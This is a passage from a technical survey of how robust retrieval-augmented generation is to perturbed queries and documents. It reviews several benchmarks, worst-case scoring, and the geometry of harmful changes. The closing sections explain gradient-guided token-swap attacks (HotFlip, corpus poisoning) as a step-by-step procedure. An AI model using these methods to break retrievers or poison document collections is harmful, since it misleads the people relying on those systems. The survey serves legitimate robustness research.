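| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| NQ | BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| NQ | BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Query changes that any user might make caused large losses. With typos in a quarter of the words, BGE lost almost half its recall on NQ. Redundant text was especially bad for BM25, which fell from 45.2% to 25.0% on BioASQ, while BGE lost only three points. BM25 fell so far because it adds up a contribution from every word in the query, so each redundant word raises the scores of passages that contain it.

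Perçin and colleagues conclude that BM25 is more robust to typos than dense retrievers are, but their figures only partly support this. BM25 lost fewer percentage points on HotpotQA and NQ, but on BioASQ it lost 15.4 points at the higher typo level, compared with 8.2 for BGE. On NQ, BM25 lost fewer points but a larger share of its original recall (52%, compared with 47% for BGE), because it started from a much lower score.

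The ambiguity results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o was instructed to make the question "unclear to answer", and one suggested edit replaces "rapper" with "artist". A vaguer question can have more than one right answer, so some of these variants aren't perturbations in the strict sense, and a retriever that returns different passages for them may be working correctly.

Perçin and colleagues also checked the variants by measuring their similarity to the originals with an embedding model. The redundant versions were the least similar, but the ambiguous ones and those with heavy typos often lowered performance more.

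### Scores that mix clean and misspelt queries

*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focuses on errors in typing and text recognition. It takes about 51,000 questions from six existing datasets and introduces three kinds of error in a ratio of 3:1:1. The most common is a misspelling from a dictionary of known mistakes. The other two replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key or with one that looks similar, as when software misreads handwriting. Each word in a chosen query has a 30% chance of being selected, and each character in a selected word has a 30% chance of being changed.

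Errors appear in 20% of the queries in one version of the benchmark and 40% in the other. The main experiments used 1,000 questions per dataset and a BGE retriever that passed three documents to the language model, either Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B. The metric is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

Averaged over both models and all six datasets, a standard RAG system scored 41.8 with no errors, 38.0 with errors in 20% of queries and 34.4 with errors in 40%. A drop of 3.8 points sounds mild, but four-fifths of the queries behind that score were untouched. If the untouched queries still averaged 41.8, the average score $x$ on the misspelt ones follows from

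$$0.8\times 41.8+0.2\,x=38.0$$

which gives about 23. The same calculation for the 40% version also gives about 23. The typos therefore cost the affected users roughly 19 points, or 45% of the original score. The mixed score may be a fair forecast for a service in which one query in five contains errors, but it says little about how the system treats a misspelt query.

Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the language model to correct queries before searching, but this made results worse. Even with no errors to correct, the score fell from 41.8 to 27.9, which they attribute to the model changing parts of the query that were already right. They did better by fine-tuning the model to correct queries with the help of retrieved documents and combining it with a retriever trained on misspelt queries. This raised the score in the 20% version to 40.2. By the same arithmetic as before, misspelt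 queries then scored about 31, so the method recovered a little under half of the loss.

The benchmark's comparison of RAG methods with errors in 40% of queries looks unreliable. On HotpotQA with Qwen2, HyDE's score rose from 9.9 to 25.1 when the share of queries with errors increased from 20% to 40%, while Iter-Retgen's fell from 35.7 to 9.7. The Qwen2 results for several methods appear to be off by one row in the published table. The scores for standard RAG don't show this problem.

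### Changing the documents as well

A RAG system can also fail because of what is in the documents. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) altered both queries and documents, using questions that a language model generated from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. The paper's abstract lists 400 documents and 48,322 questions, but the project page now lists 527 documents, which matches the paper's own breakdown, and 48,295 questions. The difference of 27 questions matches a surplus in one test set, which has 1,027 multi-passage questions, while the other two have 1,000 each. The experiments used 6,000 questions, half of which require more than one passage.

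An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RARE* (Redundancy-Aware Retrieval Evaluation, 2026), tests retrievers on collections with many similar passages, such as legal and financial archives, without altering queries or documents. It finds that retrieval can become markedly worse on these collections. This is plausible because similar passages tend to have similar scores, which leaves only a small gap at the cut-off.

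Zeng and colleagues change each query in four ways: edits to characters, edits to words, altered grammar and added irrelevant information. For the documents, they use three conditions:

- They delete the answer from the correct passage and leave the rest alone.
- They translate the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer.
- They replace the passage with the top three results from each of three embedding models.

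The scoring rule depends on what the language model already knows. If it can answer a question without any documents, it should give the right answer whatever passages it receives. If it can't, it should answer correctly when the passages contain the answer and otherwise reply that the information isn't available. The robustness score is the share of cases in which the model does what the rule requires. For query changes, this is

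$$\text{Query robustness}=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q'\in Q'} f\big(\phi(q',d_{\text{gt}}),a\big)$$

where $Q'$ is the set of altered queries, $\phi$ is the language model, $a$ is the reference answer and $f$ is 1 for acceptable behaviour and 0 otherwise. The passage $d_{\text{gt}}$ is always the correct one, regardless of the query. The separate score for real search results uses only the original query. Neither score, then, shows what happens when a typo sends the retriever to the wrong passages, even though the benchmark tests both typos and retrieval.

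The test covered nine language models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 for altered queries, 0.438 for altered documents and 0.576 for real search results. A model that gets a question wrong in its original form will usually get the altered versions wrong too, so 0.645 doesn't mean that alterations caused 35% of the answers to fail. In a separate comparison with the unaltered inputs, Zeng and colleagues found that query changes had a relatively small effect and document changes had a larger one. Among the query changes, edits to words did the most harm.

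Altered documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine models, though the paper says they were for all nine. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini did worse on real search results. The instructions to the models may have lowered the scores on altered documents. They tell the model to answer strictly from the supplied passages and to reply "no such info" if the passages don't bear on the question. But if the model knows the answer and the passage no longer contains it, the scoring rule requires the model to answer anyway, so a model that follows its instructions is scored as not robust.

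All these document changes are either neutral edits or ordinary search errors. Benchmarks with deliberately corrupted passages instead test whether someone can plant a false answer.

### When the model decides what to search for

The systems described so far search once, using the user's own words. In adaptive RAG, the language model controls the searches. Such a system can recover from a bad first search, but an altered question can also disrupt more steps.

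Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested the effect of altered queries with 500 questions from each of six datasets. Each question has six generated variants: an informal version, a less readable one, a statement, a command, one with spelling errors and one with grammatical errors. Twelve volunteers also wrote two new versions each of 600 of the questions. The paper gives the total number of queries as both 27,000 and 22,200. The smaller number fits the description, because 3,000 questions in seven versions each make 21,000 and the human rewrites add 1,200.

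The study compares two adaptive methods. DRAGIN triggers a search when the probabilities of the model's next words suggest it is unsure. Search-o1 lets the model write its own search queries as it reasons. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several facts. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The main experiments used BM25.

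| Language model | Search method | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | One search | 28.6 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| QwQ-32B | DRAGIN | 31.8 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Search-o1 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One search | 39.1 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DRAGIN | 41.0 | 23.8 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Search-o1 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 17.3 |

Letting QwQ-32B plan its own searches helped. Spelling errors lowered Search-o1's accuracy by about 13 points, similar to the loss with a single search, but Search-o1 started from a much higher accuracy. It kept 79% of that accuracy, while the single-search system kept 58%. DRAGIN did not protect Llama in the same way, and spelling errors reduced Llama's accuracy by almost half.

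A dense retriever didn't prevent the drop either. When Jang and colleagues replaced BM25 with Contriever, QwQ-32B with Search-o1 scored 59.2% on the original questions, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% on the human rewrites. The spelling errors are fairly severe, though, affecting five of the twelve words in the paper's example question.

The human rewrites are the most realistic part of the benchmark, but they also have the weakest guarantee of an unchanged answer. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in language processing or related fields. They saw the answer while rewriting and were allowed to lose or add information as long as the same answer still fitted. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The rewrite starts with "Who was born first", which asks for a person's name, while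 the scoring program still looks for a film title. Some of the measured loss may come from rewrites like this. The generated variants had a stricter check, in which two of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 100, and one passed 96% and the other 98%.

The rewrites also changed whether the system searched. With QwQ-32B, the decision to search flipped in up to 55% of cases. A model can respond differently to identical text, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test with different amounts of randomness in the model's word choice. On the SQuAD questions, the flip rate was 44.6% with randomness turned off and between 42.7% and 45.5% at the other settings, so chance isn't the main reason for the flips.

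### Did the retriever fail, or the language model?

A wrong answer to a misspelt question doesn't show which component failed. To find out, Perçin and colleagues tested the language models in two extra conditions. In the "closed-book" condition, the model receives no documents and answers from memory. In the "oracle" condition, it receives only the correct documents, as if the retriever were perfect.

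Typos caused large drops in the closed-book condition, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially at the 10% level. A language model that seems fragile in an ordinary typo benchmark may therefore do fine in a RAG system if the retriever finds the right passages. On NQ, the full systems' accuracy rose and fell with the retriever's recall.

On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, however, redundant and ambiguous wording hardly affected the dense retrievers' recall compared with how much it damaged the final answers. For each variant, Perçin and colleagues correlated the change in the final result with the change in each component. The table shows the correlations for BGE with Llama 3.1 8B.

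| Questions and change | Correlation with change in retrieval | Correlation with change in oracle answers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, 25% typos | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| NQ, redundant text | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| BioASQ, 25% typos | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| BioASQ, redundant text | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The final result correlates more strongly with the retriever's performance when queries contain typos, and with the language model's when biomedical questions contain redundant text. But all the correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that changes in retrieval account for only 16% of the variance in the final result. One likely reason is that a model can answer correctly from memory after a failed search, or make a mistake after a successful one.

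Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of typos on retrieval and on the language model. They gave the model either the misspelt or the correct question, along with documents retrieved using either version. Compared with using the misspelt question for both steps, correcting it for either step improved the answers, and correcting it for both worked best. Typos therefore do harm through both retrieval and the language model, and a benchmark that holds the documents fixed, as *RARE* does for its altered queries, can measure only the effect on the language model.

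In adaptive systems the two routes are hard to separate, because the language model writes the queries that the retriever receives. Jang and colleagues traced this for the question about the two directors. The first two searches were almost identical for the original and the rewrite. In the third, the model looked up a birth year when given the original, but was still looking for a director when given the rewrite. With the rewrite, its fourth search was for a Korean film, and its last two searches found none of the relevant documents.

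Across all the human rewrites, Search-o1 retrieved different documents more often when its queries drifted from those it wrote for the original question (a correlation of −0.75 between query similarity and document divergence). The correlation between drift and missing the relevant documents was weaker, at −0.35, and that between failed retrieval and lost accuracy was weaker still, at −0.20. The paper describes this as a causal chain, but correlations can't establish that, because hard questions might produce both more drift and more wrong answers.

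### How the benchmarks choose and score their variants

None of the four RAG benchmarks uses the retriever's responses to choose variants, and none reports accuracy or recall on each question's worst variant. All except QE-RAG test several variants of each question, so their data could be used to calculate this. For Perçin and colleagues, the lowest recall among each question's five variants would be a sampled worst case, but it can't be calculated from their averages. BGE's recall on NQ with 10% typos is 50.0%, and the lowest-of-five score could also be 50%, if half the questions always succeed, or as low as 0%, if every question fails on at least one variant.

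Jang and colleagues come closest to reporting such a figure. They count the questions for which one or both human rewrites changed the decision to search, but they don't do the same for accuracy.

| Benchmark | What changes | How variants are chosen | Main score | Minimum over variants? | Search against the retriever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perçin and colleagues | Query | Five per type, from random typos or GPT-4o | Average recall and accuracy | No | No |
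| Zhang and colleagues, QE-RAG | Query | Random errors in 20% or 40% of queries | Average F1, clean and misspelt queries together | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues, RARE | Query and documents | Fixed types of edit, plus real search results | Average share of acceptable responses | No | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Query | Six generated variants, plus two human rewrites for some questions | Average accuracy for each type | No | No |

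## Why can average scores and random sampling miss the worst case?

An older benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, does report results on each question's worst variant, but it tests language models without a retriever. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built it for *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* from varied user requests, such as deciding whether an email is spam from its subject line. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them, so each request has eleven prompts including the original. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

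| Model | Original prompt | Average of eleven | Worst of eleven | Best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |

Llama-2-70B-chat slightly outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on each request's best prompt but almost always lost on the worst. An average score can hide that difference, although these models are several generations old.

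The "worst" column is a sampled worst case, so it depends on the number of prompts. When Cao and colleagues calculated it for smaller groups of prompts, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.18 with one prompt, 21.01 with two, 13.95 with five and 9.93 with ten, compared with 9.38 with all eleven. The last three prompts lowered the score by 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55 points, so it was still falling, although Cao and colleagues concluded that ten paraphrases are enough for stable results.

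The worst prompt also differed from model to model. The three Llama models shared a worst prompt for only 2% of requests and the two Gemma models for 13%, while all seven models almost never did. Cao and colleagues tried to predict the worst prompt from the model's internal state and from the probability it assigned to the text, but neither method worked. They also asked the models to choose between their best and worst prompts, and the most accurate model chose correctly 59% of the time.

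### A minimum over noisy answers

A model's worst score can be low simply because its answers to the same prompt vary from one try to the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. If it answers eleven wordings independently, the probability that it gets all of them right is $0.8^{11}$, or 8.6%. A benchmark that counts only the worst of the eleven answers would give this model 8.6 out of 100 on average, even though wording has no effect on its accuracy.

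Cao and colleagues report no error bars, and their evidence that worst prompts are specific to each model would look much the same if it came from noise. If the worst of the eleven prompts were random, three models would agree on 0.8% of requests and two models on 9%, not far below the observed 2% and 13%. Their other measure of agreement, Kendall's W, ranges from 0 to 1 and was 0.238 across all seven models, but seven random rankings would give an average of 0.14. A value of 0.238 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between pairs of models. Noise would also explain why nothing predicted the worst prompt.

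Repeated runs would show whether a low worst-case score comes from chance or from a prompt the model consistently fails. Consider two models that both average 80% over eleven prompts. Model A has an 80% chance of success on every prompt, while model B always fails on one and has an 88% chance on each of the others. With one answer per prompt, model A gets all eleven right only 8.6% of the time and model B never does, so their worst-case scores are 8.6% and 0%, which are hard to tell apart on a small benchmark. If the tester instead runs each prompt 40 times, picks the worst prompt from the first 20 runs and scores it on the other 20, model A scores about 80% and model B still scores 0%. The second 20 runs are needed because a prompt can have the lowest score in the first 20 through bad luck.

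A simpler control is to run the original prompt eleven times and take the lowest score. The paraphrases are evidence of sensitivity to wording only if their lowest score is below that. *Compared to What?* (2026) also samples an unchanged prompt repeatedly as a control, on the grounds that the effect of a targeted change should exceed the model's ordinary variation. Its main baseline is a neutral paraphrase that alters about as much of the text as the targeted change does.

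Repeated runs also allow a finer version of the variance split in Brittlebench. For question $D$, wording $P$ and result $Y$,

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{question}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D,P])\big]}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid D,P)\big]}_{\text{repetition}}$$

Brittlebench runs each wording only once, so the last two terms can't be separated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates them in a similar model that also allows for interactions between the factors.

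Whether prompt wording or repeated sampling accounts for more of the variation depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to creative tasks. Prompts accounted for 36.43% of the variance in originality and repetition for 10.56%, whereas for fluency the figures were 4.22% and 33.70%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, may not solve the problem, because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the noise from repetition as persisting at lower temperatures.

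Scoring rules can also make models look more sensitive than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses different words. Using a language model as the judge reduced the variation substantially.

### A newer test with more rewordings

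*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured worst-prompt results on newer models with a tool called BenchDrift. The study used 500 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU and MATH-Hard. A language model reworded each question, and a second model accepted an average of 20.2 rewordings per question as having the same answer. Eight open models then answered every version. A question counts towards the worst score only if the model gets every version right, and towards the best score if it gets at least one right.

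The gap between the worst and best scores averaged 74.7 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on the original GSM8K questions, but its worst score was 38.0% and its best was 99.0%.

Scattered errors would produce some of this gap. If GPT-OSS-20B had an independent 94.8% chance of answering each version of each question correctly, it would get all 21 versions right 33% of the time. In one place Thakur and colleagues count roughly 13 rewordings, which would give 47%. The observed 38.0% lies between the two. Each model answered each version once at temperature 0, so a failure may well recur whenever a user types those exact words. But the low worst score doesn't show that the model has a particular weakness a tester could describe in advance.

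The pattern across types of rewording is better evidence of such weaknesses. Breaking a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for only 11.7%. The models also largely agreed on which types did the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This is much higher than the 0.11 for individual prompts in RobustAlpacaEval, partly because averaging each type's results over many questions reduces noise.

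Invalid rewordings are a bigger worry. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the variants. In their leading example, a problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. Phi-4 responds to the split-up version that there is not enough information. The part of that version printed in the paper contains none of the thicknesses, and if the rest omits them too, Phi-4 was right. If 2% of rewordings were invalid, about a third of the questions with 20 rewordings would have at least one invalid rewording.

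The average drop from the original score to the worst score was smaller when other models generated and checked the rewordings and judged the answers: 34 to 36 points, compared with 45.9 in the main experiment. Thakur and colleagues describe this difference as within their confidence intervals, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way.

### How many random tries are enough?

Suppose a share $p$ of a question's variants cause a failure and a tester draws $N$ of them at random. Each draw misses the failures with probability $1-p$, so the chance of finding at least one is

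$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one variant in 1,000 fails, ten random tries have a 1.0% chance of finding a failure, and 1,000 tries have a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 tries. Failures this rare would lower average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the variation between repeated typo tests in LANTERN.

By the same formula, if ten random tries all succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of the variants fail. After 1,000 successes with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%. More tries lower it further, but it reaches zero only if the tester has tried every variant.

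BenchDrift provides a rough check of the formula. Among the questions whose result changed under at least one rewording, a single rewording chosen at random revealed the change 30% of the time. If every question had the same 30% chance per rewording, five rewordings would reveal 83% of the changes and ten would reveal 97%. The actual figures were 74% and 93%, lower because the chance varies between questions and those that rarely fail need many more tries. Even the 93% overstates how well sampling works, because it counts only the changes found by the full set of rewordings, and ten is most of a set of 13.

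A tester can find the exact worst case in a small perturbation set by trying every perturbation. A forty-character question, for example, has only 39 possible swaps of neighbouring characters. Exhaustive testing becomes infeasible when the perturbation adds several tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{22}$, strings of five tokens. Even if a billion of them caused a failure, a tester trying a million random strings per second would need about nine months for a 50% chance of finding one.

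Few users would type most of these strings, so they belong only in a perturbation set that includes deliberate attacks. The formula also assumes that the tester can draw any variant in the set, but a method for sampling benign variants may never produce some of them. If a model fails on a hurried user's wording and GPT-4 never writes questions that way, then $p$ is zero for GPT-4's paraphrases, and no number of them will reveal the failure.

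### Why harmful directions are rare

The geometry of a dense retriever suggests why harmful changes can be both small and hard to find by chance. Suppose all vectors have length one, and a query vector $q$ has similarity 0.80 to passage B, which contains the answer, and 0.75 to passage C, which doesn't. B and C have similarity 0.70 to each other, and only one of them can take the last place in the top-k.

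B leads by a gap $g$ of 0.05. The gradient of this gap with respect to the query vector is $w=B-C$, whose length is $\sqrt{1+1-2\times0.70}$, or 0.775. A change $\delta$ to the query vector changes the gap by $w^\top\delta$. The gap shrinks fastest when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, so the shortest change that closes it has length

$$\frac{g}{|w|}=\frac{0.05}{0.775}\approx0.065$$

If the change points in a random direction, only its component along $w$ affects the gap. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length one has a typical component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given line, so the change needs to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer to have the same effect. For $d=768$ this is a factor of 28, which gives a length of about 1.8, nearly twice the length of the query vector. Half of all random directions also increase B's lead.

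Wang and Yu (2025) plotted this effect for a BERT-based retriever in *DeRAG*. They moved a query vector along the steepest direction they could find and along another at right angles to it. Similarity to a target passage rose almost steadily along the first and stayed flat along the second. The plot is more an illustration than a test, because the similarity formula already implies roughly this shape. In the same paper, optimised additions to queries did better than random ones.

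Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. A classifier divides its input space into regions, one per label, and the shortest harmful change is one that just reaches the nearest boundary. They showed that a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long to cross a flat boundary, and that a similar result holds when the boundary curves only slightly.

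Fawzi and colleagues also analysed changes that are partly random. If a tester can search for the worst change only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, meaning all combinations of $m$ random directions, the required length falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. Searching 1% of the dimensions therefore reduces it to about ten times the minimum. On four image classifiers, the average distances they measured were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to further kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

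The table applies these results to passages B and C. The rows for many random directions assume the directions are independent of one another.

| Choice of direction | Approximate length needed |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 1.8 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.55 |
| Best direction in a random 50-dimensional subspace | 0.25 |
| Best of 3.4 × 10²² random directions | 0.2 |
| Directly against the gradient | 0.065 |

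A real collection contains many more than two passages, and any of them might overtake B, so random changes are more dangerous than the example implies. For the top result among 21 million passages, the flat-boundary theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that a random change must be at least about four times the minimum length to displace it. The true ratio may be much higher than four, but the factor of 28 applies only to a contest between two passages.

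### Words are not random directions

The geometric argument is exact for the ranking step, because a dot product is linear in the query vector, but it doesn't cover the encoder that turns text into that vector. A user or attacker can only change the text, and each edit makes the vector jump to another point, so they can't move it by 0.065 in a chosen direction. Even if a harmful vector lies close to the query vector, there may be no text that produces it, though there are so many possible strings that some may land close enough.

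Typos also seem to do far more damage than random movements of the query vector would. In 768 dimensions, even a random move of length 0.28, which turns the vector by about 16 degrees, would close a gap of 0.05 less than once in a billion tries. Yet in Perçin and colleagues' tests, typos in 10% of words reduced BGE's recall on Natural Questions by more than a fifth. Very small gaps may explain part of this, since a random move of length 0.28 closes a gap of 0.005 about a quarter of the time. Typos also probably move the query in directions that matter for ranking. For example, a misspelt name removes the part of the query that singled out the right passage. Random sampling of typos can therefore find many more failures than the geometric argument predicts, although it may still miss the most harmful typo.

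The evidence for a gradient-based account is more indirect for language models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a model as a continuous function and uses its gradient to approximate how much the log probability of the next token differs between two prompts with the same meaning. The resulting upper bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

### What errors under noise reveal

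Random tests can also reveal that a worst case is close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied image classifiers with Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to every pixel value. If the boundary is flat, a fraction $\mu$ of noisy images is misclassified and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the nearest error lies at a distance of

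$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, let 1% of noisy images cause errors at $\sigma=0.1$. The formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, however, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. Errors in 1% of distant random samples thus imply an error 24 times closer.

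The same formula applies to passages B and C. If random changes with a typical length of 0.77 swapped them 1% of the time, a tester could infer, without computing a gradient, that a change of 0.065 is enough to swap them.

The nearest errors that Ford and colleagues found by gradient search in several image classifiers were mostly about as far away as this formula predicts. They also used a theorem that applies to boundaries of any shape. For a given error rate under noise, no boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy image than a flat one does.

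If random noise causes failures, smaller harmful changes are likely to exist, but a lack of failures doesn't rule them out. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tries and knows that the boundary is flat can conclude with 95% confidence that the nearest error is at least $2.7\sigma$ away. Without knowing that the boundary is flat, the tester can't infer any minimum distance.

One of the paper's examples shows how far off an estimate based on one kind of error can be. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

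Another exception was a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. It became more robust to small worst-case changes but no better under noise, so a noise test would have missed the improvement. Text poses a further difficulty, because no one can add Gaussian noise to a typed question. The theorem doesn't apply to random typos or paraphrases, so it can't be used to convert an error rate on them into a distance.

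### Random and gradient-guided edits to text

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adversarial and random changes to text. The researchers took 300 passages from Wikipedia articles and replaced up to 5% or 30% of the tokens at randomly chosen positions. The adversarial version used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements at each position, tried each one and kept the most damaging. The control put a random token in every position the attack had changed. The study covered four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models.

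The outcome is the model's average loss when it predicts each next token, so higher is worse. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose loss on clean text was 3.92:

| Tokens replaced | Random replacements | Gradient-guided replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| Up to 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 |

At the 5% level, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 2.0% on clean text to 0.8% with random replacements and 0.5% with gradient-guided ones. Gradient-guided replacements increased loss about 1.6 times as much as random ones at both levels, and they did more damage than random ones in all six models.

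This gap is moderate and far below the factor of 28 in the vector example, though the two aren't directly comparable because one is a ratio of losses and the other a ratio of lengths. Chan and colleagues also limited the attack by choosing the positions at random and optimising only the replacements. An attack that also searched for the most vulnerable positions might do more harm. Moreover, a random token in the middle of a sentence is already a severe disruption, whereas replacing words with synonyms at the 5% level raised the loss only to 4.21.

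The gradient may also contribute less to the advantage than the comparison suggests. When Chan and colleagues reduced the shortlist to the single replacement that the gradient favoured most, the loss at the 30% level was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. This fits with text being discrete, because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. Most of the extra damage came from trying 50 candidates and keeping the most damaging, but the random control tried only one token per position. A fairer control would also keep the most damaging of 50 random tokens at each position.

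## How do gradient-based attacks find inputs that break retrieval?

Chan and colleagues' attack used a gradient to shortlist replacements for a token and then tried each one. Most gradient-based attacks on retrieval work much the same way, whether they alter the query or add documents to the collection. The idea comes from *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked text classifiers.

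### Estimating the effect of a swap

An encoder first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and computes everything else from these vectors. Suppose a tester wants to raise a score $J$, such as the similarity between a query and a wrong passage, by replacing one token. A 30-token text with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has 975,000 possible single swaps, and measuring each one exactly requires a separate run of the encoder.

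A single gradient gives a rough estimate for all of them. The encoder runs forward once to compute $J$ and backward once to compute how $J$ responds to small movements of each token's embedding. If the current token has the embedding $e_t$ and a candidate replacement has the embedding $e_v$, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\Delta J\approx(e_v-e_t)^\top\,\nabla_{e_t}J$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that $J$ keeps changing at its current rate all the way from the old token to the new one. Because the term involving $e_t$ is the same for every candidate, ranking the whole vocabulary for one position takes only one dot product per candidate, as the derivation in *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on RAG systems, shows.

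*GlitchMiner* (2024) found that the approximation can fail when the replacement lies far from the original token. In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the gradient at the current token is (2, 1), so the estimated effect of moving by $(x,y)$ is $2x+y$, but the true effect is $2x+y-1.5x^2$.

| Replacement | Movement | Estimated change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
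| "pier" | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "sail" | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| "cargo" | (1.6, 0.2) | 3.40 | −0.44 |

The estimate ranks "cargo" first by a wide margin, but that swap lowers the score. The other two estimates are nearly right because curvature has little effect over short distances in the $x$ direction.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared estimated and true rankings of token swaps in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. The swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, but the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,500. The gradient therefore works well for shortlisting tokens but poorly for picking one, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that its top-ranked replacement did barely more damage than a random one.

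### From one swap to an attack

The original HotFlip relied on the estimates and used a beam search, which keeps several promising texts at each step, to combine swaps. Later attacks usually add an exact test. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), for example, tests the 50 most promising tokens at each position because the approximation is imperfect. The usual procedure is now:

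1. Compute the gradient of the score for the current text.
2. Estimate the effect of each possible swap and shortlist the best.
3. Run the model on each shortlisted text to get its exact score.
4. Keep the best swap if it improves the score, then start again.

The search can stop at a text that no shortlisted swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. Su and colleagues point out that an attack that picks positions at random can also keep retesting failed swaps. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful input exists, because the search may have got stuck.

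Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Random character changes were less effective. People sorted the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals (85.71% compared with 87.49%), so the changes had mostly preserved the correct category.

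Swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found successful attacks with one or two swaps for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had originally labeled correctly. The attacks on retrieval described below have no such rules, which may partly explain their success.

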